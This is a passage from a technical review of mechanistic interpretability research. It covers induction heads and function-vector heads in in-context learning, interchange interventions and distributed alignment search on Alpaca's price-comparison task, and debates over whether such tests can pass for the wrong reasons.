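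A high FV score also doesn't show how a head works out the task from the examples. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue make this criticism of ablation studies of induction heads and task vectors, saying they show "how much but not how" components affect in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt provide some evidence about what FV heads write. They added up the average outputs of the top FV heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the network. Most of the models then recovered much of their accuracy on prompts with shuffled answers, though Pythia 2.8B did not.

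Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached a different conclusion about two models that Yin and Steinhardt did not test, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing a few induction heads reduced performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to near chance. On language tasks, the models then gained almost nothing from examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to induction heads that also carry function vectors. This is plausible, but confirming it for these two models would require repeating the exclusion experiment on them. Crosbie and Shutova also blocked particular induction attention patterns, which targets the claimed operation more closely than removing whole heads.

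Induction heads may still matter while a network is learning to use examples. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to rise. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high FV scores had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined, but heads that ended up as induction heads never had high FV scores.

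Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the network learn the FV mechanism later. Some heads may instead do both, and only look less like induction heads as their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation because removing FV heads with low induction scores also greatly impairs in-context learning, but they call it a conjecture. One could test it by preventing induction heads from forming during training and checking whether FV heads still appear.

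### Copying words instead of tokens

The standard induction score uses random tokens, so it can only identify heads that copy one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. If a text contains "windowpane", split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", a token-level induction head about to repeat the word attends to "window". A head that copies the whole word should attend to "ane", because models tend to gather a word's meaning at its last token.

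They used activation patching to find these heads in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The clean prompt repeated a random sequence followed by a name or phrase of several tokens. The corrupted prompt replaced the first copy with other random tokens. They patched each head at the position just before the phrase and measured how much this raised the probability of the phrase's second token. A head that raises the second token's probability before the network has reached the first is probably carrying the whole phrase. For comparison, they measured how much each head raised the probability of the next token in a purely random sequence.

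Few heads ranked near the top for both token copying and phrase copying, and the two scores were uncorrelated. The phrase-copying heads were not just copying several tokens at once, since no head's effect on the second token of a random sequence was more than a third as large as the strongest effect on phrases. Some heads did both kinds of copying. For example, head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b had the third-highest token-copying score and also attended to the ends of words.

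Feucht and colleagues then removed each group and gave the models a list of ten words to repeat, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms:

| Task | Concept-level heads removed | Token-level heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Largely unaffected |
| Copying random tokens | Largely unaffected | Fails |
| Copying English words | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |

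The table describes Llama-2-7b. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the results of removing token-level heads from Pythia-6.9b were less clear. After the researchers removed 32 token-level heads from Llama-2-7b, it paraphrased a sentence that it should have copied word for word. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same meaning.

Because each removal spares what the other damages, these results are better evidence of the heads' roles than a single ablation would be. They also suggest that Yin and Steinhardt's finding applies mainly to token-level induction. A head that attends to the end of a word scores low on random tokens, which don't form words. Feucht and colleagues argue that concept-level heads may matter more for in-context learning in general, though their word lists test only a small part of it.

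### Labels that depend on thresholds and inputs

All these comparisons depend on which heads count as induction heads. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, examined this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their task, the model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. They varied how common the words were in the models' training data and used automated circuit discovery to find the connections that mattered for each group of words, which gave them 75 circuits.

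The circuits differed considerably. In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits for different groups of words shared on average 37% of their combined connections. But two circuits for fresh samples from the same group shared only 39%, so most of the variation did not come from word frequency. Connections that appeared for only one group also kept 81% to 97% of their benefit on the other groups. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found for at least three of the five kinds of input were enough to reach nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

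Finding different circuits for different inputs is therefore weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. To check that their method could detect a difference in mechanism, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The circuits for the two cues had much less in common, and findings about one did not carry over to the other.

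They also assigned roles to heads based on attention. A head could be an induction head if it put more than 15% of its attention on the relevant position, or a previous-token head if it put more than 20% on the preceding token. A third threshold, 30%, identified heads that mostly attend to the first token of the text. To receive a label outright, a head also had to exceed that label's threshold by clearly more than it exceeded the others. Halving or doubling all the thresholds changed between 7% and 35% of the labels.

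The labels also depended on how the pattern was defined. For their main labels, Makou and colleagues measured attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which Wang and colleagues would call a duplicate token pattern. When they instead measured attention to the token after that copy, as in the usual definition of induction, 13.1% of the labels changed. This was about 140 of the 1,088 heads in the five models, more than the 100 heads that showed the usual induction pattern.

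Counts of induction heads from different papers are therefore hard to compare. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found 5, 2 and 1 induction heads among the 30 highest-ranked heads in models with 124, 160 and 410 million parameters respectively. The paper suggests that larger models spread the work over more, less specialised heads. But the smallest model also had different training data, and the counts include only heads that rank highly on the paper's own measure. In Pythia 1.4B, Makou and colleagues found 25 heads with the usual pattern.

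Some conclusions held when the threshold changed. At every threshold they tried, previous-token heads were more common in the connections shared by every kind of input than elsewhere, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The weights also suggest that heads with the usual induction pattern read the output of earlier previous-token heads more strongly than other heads in the same layers do.

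### Which claims hold, and in which models

The induction-head attention pattern is well established in models ranging from two layers to about 8 billion parameters. Heads show it to different degrees, so a count of induction heads should include the test and threshold used. In the larger models, this pattern is only one way of copying, since concept-level heads attend to different positions.

The most detailed evidence for the two-head mechanism comes from Redwood Research's two-layer model, and it supports only a version of the mechanism with extra inputs to the queries and keys. The Pythia results indicate that similar pairs of heads do much of the copying in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but they do not test a complete account of what determines where each head attends. Yin and Steinhardt, and Feucht and colleagues, studied larger models, and their evidence is about which heads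 matter for which tasks.

The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning in general is best supported for small attention-only models, where "in-context learning" means predicting later tokens better than earlier ones. During training, induction heads may also help larger models learn to use examples. For few-shot tasks in trained models with more than 1 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt's results are evidence against the claim, and Crosbie and Shutova's results don't settle it for the models they tested.

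## Price comparison in Alpaca and interchange interventions

In the circuit studies, researchers usually found the components first and then worked out what they do. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite order, which Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where". They wrote down several small algorithms that would solve a task, then searched a language model for activations that behave like the algorithms' variables. The model was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers made by training LLaMA to follow instructions.

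The task is a price game in which the prompt gives a range and a price, and asks for "yes" if the price lies within the range and "no" otherwise. All amounts have two decimals and lie between 0.00 and 9.99. Alpaca answers about 85% of random cases correctly without training on the game. Wu and colleagues wanted a task with an intermediate step, and had trouble finding others that models of this size could do.

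### An algorithm with named variables

One of their candidate algorithms has two intermediate variables, here called L and U:

1. L is true if the price is at least the lower bound.
2. U is true if the price is at most the upper bound.
3. The answer is "yes" if L and U are both true.

Many other programs give the same answers. The hypothesis is that Alpaca also computes L and U on the way to its answer.

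To test this, researchers need an alignment map, which specifies the part of an activation that stands for each variable and which of that part's values mean "true" or "false". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which gives the general theory behind the method, constructs the assignment of values from the inputs, so researchers don't have to write it by hand. They run the network on an input and assign the resulting activation the value the variable has when the algorithm runs on the same input. If two inputs produce the same activation but differ in L, no consistent assignment exists, and the hypothesis fails for that part of the network.

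### One swap with actual prices

An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. The source prompt supplies the value of one variable, and the base prompt supplies everything else. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the swapped variable is L:

| | Range | Price | L | U | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 2.50 to 7.50 | 1.50 | false | true | no |
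| Source prompt | 3.50 to 8.50 | 9.50 | true | false | no |
| Base prompt with L from the source | 2.50 to 7.50 | 1.50 | true | true | yes |

The last row is the algorithm's prediction. To make the matching swap in Alpaca, the researchers run the source prompt and store the part of the activation they aligned with L. They then run the base prompt with the stored part inserted. The swap succeeds if Alpaca answers "yes".

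The network half of this procedure is ordinary activation patching. The algorithm adds the prediction that Alpaca will answer "yes", although the right answer to both prompts is "no". If the swapped part held Alpaca's final answer, inserting it would give "no". If it held only the price, Alpaca would compare 9.50 with the range 2.50 to 7.50 and again answer "no". A "yes" is therefore evidence against both alternatives.

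### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of prompts and count how often the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/n) × Σ [ N(b, Z ← s) = A(b, V ← s) ]

Here n is the number of pairs, b is the base prompt and s is the source prompt. N(b, Z ← s) is the network's answer on b when the part Z of its activation is set to the value it has on s. A(b, V ← s) is the algorithm's answer on b when the variable V is set to its value on s. The square brackets equal 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If the answers match for 860 of 1,000 pairs, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 0.86.

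If every prompt were its own source, the swaps would change nothing and IIA would equal ordinary task accuracy. With different sources, the two can differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced IIA, reports that training on additional examples gave consistently excellent task accuracy but very low IIA. A network can therefore get the answers right without the proposed variables, at least in the places where the researchers looked.

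*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange interventions. It illustrates them with a network that adds three numbers and is hypothesized to start by adding the first two. If an activation holds that partial sum, moving it from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should make the network output 4 + 5 + 3, or 12.

They applied it to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with words like "every", "no" and "not". The rules that generated the right answers form a tree-shaped algorithm, in which the relation between two phrases depends on the relations between their parts. A network based on BERT, an early transformer, was right 88% of the time, and its activations partly followed this algorithm. An LSTM, an older type of network, was right 46% of the time, and its activations showed no sign of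 the algorithm. The comparison suggests that the BERT network did well because it had learned something like the algorithm, but two networks are too few to establish this.

### Why a variable may lie in a direction

These early experiments tried possible locations one by one, and assumed that each variable has its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show how this can fail in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Their example is a tiny network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons:

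h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when p and q are both 1, and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

Suppose we align h1 with p and swap it from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The algorithm now has p = 1 and q = 1 and predicts "true". In the network, h1 takes its source value of 0.60 and h2 keeps its base value of 0.94. They sum to 1.54, so the output is "false". The swap fails because each neuron carries a mixture of p and q.

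But 0.94 × h1 + 0.34 × h2 equals p, and −0.34 × h1 + 0.94 × h2 equals q. If we swap the first combination and keep the second, the neurons' activations become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88 and the output is "true". The network does hold p and q separately, along two directions in activation space that are the neurons' axes rotated by 20 degrees.

### Learning the rotation

In a large network nobody knows the right angle in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns it from the swaps. Let h be the activation vector at one place in the network and R a rotation matrix. A swap in the rotated space is

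h new = R⁻¹ ( m × R h source + (1 − m) × R h base )

where m is a list with one entry per dimension, 1 for the dimensions to swap and 0 for the rest. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a base and a source prompt, and compute the algorithm's answer after the swap.
2. Rotate both activations, swap the chosen dimensions, rotate back and let the network finish its run.
3. Measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's answer.
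4. Adjust R slightly to reduce this error.

The network's weights never change. Only the rotation does.

In this version the researchers have to decide how many dimensions a variable gets. Wu and colleagues' extension, Boundless DAS, learns this too, by replacing the zeros and ones in m with a smooth function:

m_i = σ((i − a)/T) × σ((b − i)/T)

The function σ rises gradually from 0 to 1, and a and b mark the two edges of the swapped block of dimensions. Training adjusts a and b along with the rotation. The temperature T starts at 50 and falls to 0.1, so the edges go from very blurred to almost sharp. Each variable ended up with 5% to 10% of the dimensions in runs that found a good alignment, while the block shrank to nothing in runs that found none.

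Alpaca's activation at one token has 4,096 numbers, so the rotation matrix has almost 17 million entries. Wu and colleagues trained it on 20,000 swaps and measured IIA on 1,000 new ones, repeating this for many layers and token positions. A search with this much freedom might find directions that can steer a network even though the network doesn't normally use them, so the control experiments matter as much as the scores.

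### Four candidate algorithms

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, each of which solves the price game perfectly. Testing the answers alone could never separate them.

| Candidate | Intermediate variables | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is at least the lower bound | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether the price is at most the upper bound | 0.86 |
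| Mid-point distance | How far the price is from the middle of the range | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 |

Each score is the best over all layers and positions, and the best of three training runs, which biases all four upward. Always choosing the more common answer would score about 0.66, and the last two candidates do barely better. The first two score close to 0.85, Alpaca's accuracy on the game. A score near 1 was unlikely because the algorithm never makes a mistake and Alpaca does. The left-boundary score can exceed 0.85 because the swaps are different cases from the ordinary prompts.

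The two highest-scoring algorithms can both correctly describe the same network, because the left-boundary algorithm is the two-boundary algorithm with U left out of the description. Wu and colleagues attribute the two-boundary algorithm's slightly lower score to the difficulty of aligning two variables at once.

Both algorithms aligned best around layer 10 at token position 75, one or two tokens after the price. IIA there was higher than at any earlier position. It dropped at the next four tokens and was high again at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca finishes the boundary checks around position 75 and later copies the results to the last token. The scores for the two weaker candidates had no such clear pattern.

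### Changed prompts

If the rotation had picked up something peculiar to the training prompts, it should fail on different ones. Wu and colleagues therefore kept learned alignments fixed and changed the prompts in three ways:

| Change | Candidate tested | Task accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the range 5.49 to 8.49, test on 2.51 to 5.51 | Left boundary | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Add an unrelated sentence before the instructions | Left and right boundary | 0.84 | 0.83 |
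| Ask for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" | Left and right boundary | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The new range is the most informative of these because the lower bound was always 5.49 during training. A direction that only recorded whether the price was at least 5.49 would have been wrong for most prices within the new range. The unrelated sentences, such as one about koalas taking a nap, also moved the price to a later position in the prompt.

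With "True" and "False", the alignment failed only in the top few layers at the last token. We would expect a difference there if the model first decides whether the price is in the range and then chooses the word for it.

Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly. IIA for the two-boundary algorithm was 0.71, and the pattern across layers and positions had a correlation of 0.84 with the main result. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. The pattern is better evidence for this than the IIA score, which is no higher than the rejected algorithms' scores on ordinary prompts.

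### Controls

One control replaced the learned rotation with a random one. At layer 10 and position 75, this lowered IIA for the two-boundary algorithm from 0.83 to 0.53. The two rejected algorithms scored about 0.60 there with a random rotation, so training improved their scores only slightly, even at the best place in the network.

The other control applied the search to a LLaMA model with random weights, which cannot play the game. In its first layer, IIA ranged from 0 to 0.69 depending on the token, so the best alignment did about as well as always choosing the more common answer. The search had found directions that push the output towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. It could just as easily find directions that push the output towards "dog" and "give". With the changed prompts, IIA fell to 0 for all of these alignments, and they also failed on a second random model.

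Geiger, Wu and colleagues had seen a related effect in small networks with random weights. DAS could not raise IIA above chance when the hidden layer was an ordinary size, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Wu and colleagues expect very large models to be more prone to such accidental structure. The high scores on Alpaca are convincing mainly because the same alignments also worked on prompts not used in the search.

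Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) later compared DAS with other ways of finding variables. Their benchmark, *MIB*, covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. DAS was the best method for locating variables, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage here because it trains on swaps labelled with the algorithm's answers, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without using the algorithm.

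### What the result explains and what it leaves out

The Alpaca study identifies intermediate variables, locates them and shows that later layers use them. It doesn't explain how the first ten layers use the digits of "1.50" and "2.50" to compare the two numbers. The algorithm checks whether the price is at least the lower bound in a single step, so the score would be the same whether Alpaca compared the numbers digit by digit or subtracted one from the other.

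The activation at layer 10 might not hold a yes-or-no value. Suppose it holds the price minus the lower bound, and a later layer checks whether this difference is negative. In the worked example, the difference is −1.00 for the base prompt and 6.00 for the source prompt. If 6.00 is inserted into the base run, the later check gives the same result as setting L to true. Every other swap would also agree with the algorithm, because the alignment map labels every difference that isn't negative "true". The swapped block is large enough to hold more than a yes-or-no value, since it has about 200 to 400 dimensions (5% to 10% of 4,096) and a yes-or-no value needs only one.

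Geiger, Wu and colleagues devised another test for this kind of ambiguity. After finding the dimensions that represent a variable, they learn a second rotation within those dimensions and look for the variable's inputs. They tried this on two networks and got very different results.

The first was a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. A variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", had an IIA of 100%. But the second rotation split this variable into two parts, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. This means the activation stored the two words separately, and a later step must have computed how they are related.

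The second network received four objects, w, x, y and z, and had to decide whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" were both true or both false. The proposed algorithm computes the two equalities first and then compares them. DAS aligned both equalities with IIA of up to 100%, while the best alignment with separate groups of neurons reached 73%. When the researchers looked for the identity of w inside the dimensions for "w equals x", IIA was about 50%, which is chance level. The network keeps the result of the comparison and discards the objects. This is the stronger of the two findings, although the researchers measured IIA on the same swaps they used to train the rotations.

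Wu and colleagues report no such second search in Alpaca, so the activation at layer 10 may hold the price and the lower bound side by side. The transfer to a new range does not rule this out, because a pair of numbers would transfer just as well.

An IIA of 100% would show that the algorithm is a correct description, but not that it is the only correct one. A low score is also inconclusive, because the variable might be encoded in a way that no rotation can isolate, it might be spread over several tokens, or the researchers might not have thought of the right algorithm. Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), the project's own summary, acknowledges that in many real applications nobody knows the candidate algorithms beforehand.

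### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

*Causal Abstraction*, whose final version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, states what it means for an algorithm to describe a network correctly. Let τ be the function that translates the network's states into the algorithm's. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network N if

τ( N with intervention i ) = H with intervention τ(i)

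for every intervention i that the translation covers. We can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and make it in the algorithm, and we should end up in the same state. IIA is a graded version of this condition. It considers only swaps, compares only the final answers, and reports how often they agree instead of requiring that they always do.

In the theory, every such translation is built from three operations: leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Describing Alpaca by L alone leaves out U, and calling every non-negative difference "true" merges values. Both simplifications are legitimate, so two algorithms at different levels of detail can both be correct, and a correct algorithm can reveal little about the operations underneath.

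*Causal Abstraction* also describes causal scrubbing in these terms. Scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose which inputs to take activations from, and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. It therefore tests a much simpler model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the network is scrubbed. The test is whether the network behaves the same when the switch is on.

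In the price game, scrubbing could replace Alpaca's layer-10 activation for 1.50 in the range 2.50 to 7.50 with its activation for 2.00 in the range 3.50 to 8.50. Each price is below the lower bound of its range, so L is false for both and the answer should stay "no". Scrubbing would never use the activation for 9.50 instead, because that would make L true. Only an interchange intervention can test the prediction that this swap changes the answer to "yes".

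## Interchange tests passed for the wrong reason

A swap can produce the answer the algorithm predicts through a pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs, or because the alignment map itself performs the algorithm's computation. In both cases the score is good even though the algorithm doesn't describe how the network gets its own answers.

### A patch that opens an inactive route

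Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches along a single direction in activation space. Let a be a component's activation on the source prompt, b its activation on the base prompt, and v a direction of length 1. The patch replaces only the part of b that lies along v:

b patched = b + (v·a − v·b) v

Here v·a is the amount of a that lies along v. The patch can change the output only if the two prompts differ along v and later layers respond to changes along v. A direction that the network uses for a variable has both properties. Makelov and colleagues noticed that a direction can also get the two properties from unrelated sources.

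They illustrate this in a plane. Suppose activations differ between prompts only along the horizontal axis, which no later layer reads. They call such a direction causally disconnected. The vertical axis does affect the output, but the activation along it is 0 on every ordinary prompt, so they call it dormant. Let the source be a = (−1, 0), the base b = (1, 0), and v the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. Then v·a − v·b = −√2, and

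b patched = (1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The diagonal patch changes the vertical value from 0 to −1, so the output changes. Patching along the horizontal axis or replacing the whole activation gives (−1, 0), which has the same effect on the later layers as the original, so the output stays the same. Patching along the vertical axis changes nothing, because both prompts have a 0 there. Only the diagonal patch changes the output, and it does so by creating an activation that neither prompt produces.

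The same thing can happen in a network that works perfectly. Makelov and colleagues built one with three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and the output 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3, which always equals x. The input reaches the output through h3. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching h3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal between h1 and h2 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Judged by the output alone, the diagonal represents the input as well as h3 does.

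### Name position and facts

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object circuit, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers information about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP, which lies between these heads and the name movers. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for name position in that MLP's 3,072 neurons. The MLP writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations are causally disconnected.

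Each pair of prompts differed only in the order of the two names, and a successful patch would make the network prefer the subject's name. The metric was the relative drop in the logit difference (LD), 1 − LD patched / LD original. It is 0% if the patch does nothing, 100% if it removes the preference for the right name, and more than 100% if it reverses the preference on average.

| What they patched, at the last word | Drop in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
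|---|---|---|
| Direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the part that name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the plane. Most of its effect depends on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the entire layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The test prompts had new names, objects, places and templates, so the effect did not come from overfitting to particular sentences. After replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect.

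"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" also applies distributed alignment search (DAS) to factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For a pair of facts, DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that, when patched, made the network complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when the patch left out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, and patching the whole layer had almost no effect. The patch could therefore change the answer without locating where the network recalls it.

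### A direction that passed further checks

The residual-stream direction in the table is their success case, and they had evidence for it beyond its 74.8%. They computed the direction along which a small change most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. This direction's cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Activations along both directions clearly separated prompts with different name orders.

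Makelov and colleagues could not remove a disconnected part exactly, because later components together read every direction of the residual stream. Instead, they used the 192 dimensions that the three name movers' queries can read. The DAS direction had 91% of its length in those dimensions, whereas a random direction would have about half. They also studied how the DAS direction behaves on ordinary web text. S-inhibition heads write to it, which matches the circuit. The location also matters, because everything that earlier layers contribute at the last word must pass through the residual stream but can bypass an MLP layer.

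Their standard for a faithful direction is therefore that it should both vary with the input and carry the effect, without needing a large disconnected part. Evidence about which components write to and read from the direction should support this. The standard is demanding, and in this case they relied on an earlier circuit analysis to know where to look.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the Alpaca researchers, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Activations vary with the input in many directions, and later layers ignore some of them. A direction that the network uses can therefore overlap with ignored ones, so it is not necessarily spurious if it loses some effect when researchers remove the disconnected part.

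They illustrate this with h3 in the three-unit network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject h3.

This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its original length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define a patch for directions of length 1. If we rescale the remainder to that length, the patch gives 5 and h3 passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the result worse, but it makes the result better. Even with rescaling, the check doesn't distinguish h3 from the misleading diagonal in this network. Only one direction reaches the output, so both have the same rescaled remainder and both pass.

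Their objections to the language-model experiments are stronger. They see an interchange accuracy of 4.2%, in a model that solves the task 91.6% of the time, as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can drop a lot without changing the answer. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about 50%, but the network still gives the same name. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the preference halfway matters, and three like it would reverse the answer. That is a fair reason to use the measure for single components, but the name-position example would not have passed an ordinary interchange test.

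The factual-recall patches succeeded, but each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction is consistent with a trivial algorithm that returns the source prompt's answer. A meaningful test would train a direction on many facts and evaluate it on others.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues reran the name-position experiment and got interchange accuracies of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They also traced where the information appears, and found that accuracy rose from about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8 to 48% in the output of its attention heads and 69% after the layer. No single head in the layer scored above 0%, but leaving out heads 8.6 and 8.10, both S-inhibition heads, reduced the combined score most.

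Researchers still disagree about whether a variable that appears only under intervention belongs to the network's structure. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported example as a discovery about latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues want to know which parts produce the answer on ordinary inputs, so they consider an inactive route the wrong explanation. They concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, where rotating the hidden layer lets the diagonal and h3 swap roles. In a transformer, the corresponding rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components. Atticus Geiger co-wrote the reply by Wu and colleagues and later became a co-author of the published version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

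### Any algorithm, given a free enough map

DAS at least restricts itself to rotations. The definition of causal abstraction allows other reversible functions, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers use them. With φ as the alignment map, a swap becomes

h new = φ⁻¹( φ(h base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h source) )

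They proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that meets five conditions, some φ makes every swap agree with the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then 100%. The conditions are:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
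- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation leads to that answer.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail in some networks.

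A simplified version of the price game shows why the result makes the test uninformative. Let L be true when the price is at least the lower bound. Every prompt has its own activation, so φ can map each activation to two labels, the prompt's identity and the value of L. The network doesn't need to have computed L, because φ can look it up from the prompt's identity. Now suppose we swap in "L is true" for a base prompt whose price is too low. No real prompt has this combination of labels, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activation, including one that makes the network answer "yes". Because the map supplies both the variable and the predicted answer, a rival algorithm with different variables could also get a perfect score.

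The theorem shows only that such a map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from a limited number of swaps, or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

### Random networks that pass

To see whether training finds such maps in practice, Sutter, Minder and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, whose size they could vary. They first repeated the DAS experiment in which a small network decides whether two equalities have the same truth value. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the equalities are easiest to find in earlier layers. With the more flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about their location. The most flexible map also reached an IIA of more than 80% on a network with random weights.

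One candidate algorithm, which stores only the first object, stayed near 50% with every map they tried, although by the theorem a suitable map exists. They suspect their maps were too small.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The algorithm had one variable, indicating which of two orders the names follow. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learn the task. With the flexible map, IIA was perfect at every size when the weights were random. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because a random network doesn't solve the task. The map can therefore supply an ability that the network lacks.

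The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every step, even before training. The rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. This makes rotations look more trustworthy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The rotation sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

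When training and testing used different names, the flexible map's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low. Earlier tests had used new sentences but not entirely new names. Testing on new names would therefore have revealed the problem with the map, although it did not reveal the problem with Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction.

### Which maps to allow

An obvious reply is to permit only simple maps, but the choice of which ones has to come from evidence about how networks store information, because the formal theory doesn't specify them. *Causal Abstraction* allows re-encodings of a network's variables, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes how an abstraction carries over to a network after a reversible re-encoding.

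Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This supports using linear maps by default. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations, and researchers who search mainly with linear maps are unlikely to find them in language models. Sutter, Minder and colleagues advise using a linear map when there is reason to expect a linear representation, and otherwise reporting how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

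Some of the same researchers later found that linear maps can also let a wrong algorithm pass. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an absurd algorithm in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. A competent model does not work this way, but it does have one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". An alignment map can connect the two.

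They proved that an invertible linear map can do this whenever

gap / spread > (m + s) / (2d)

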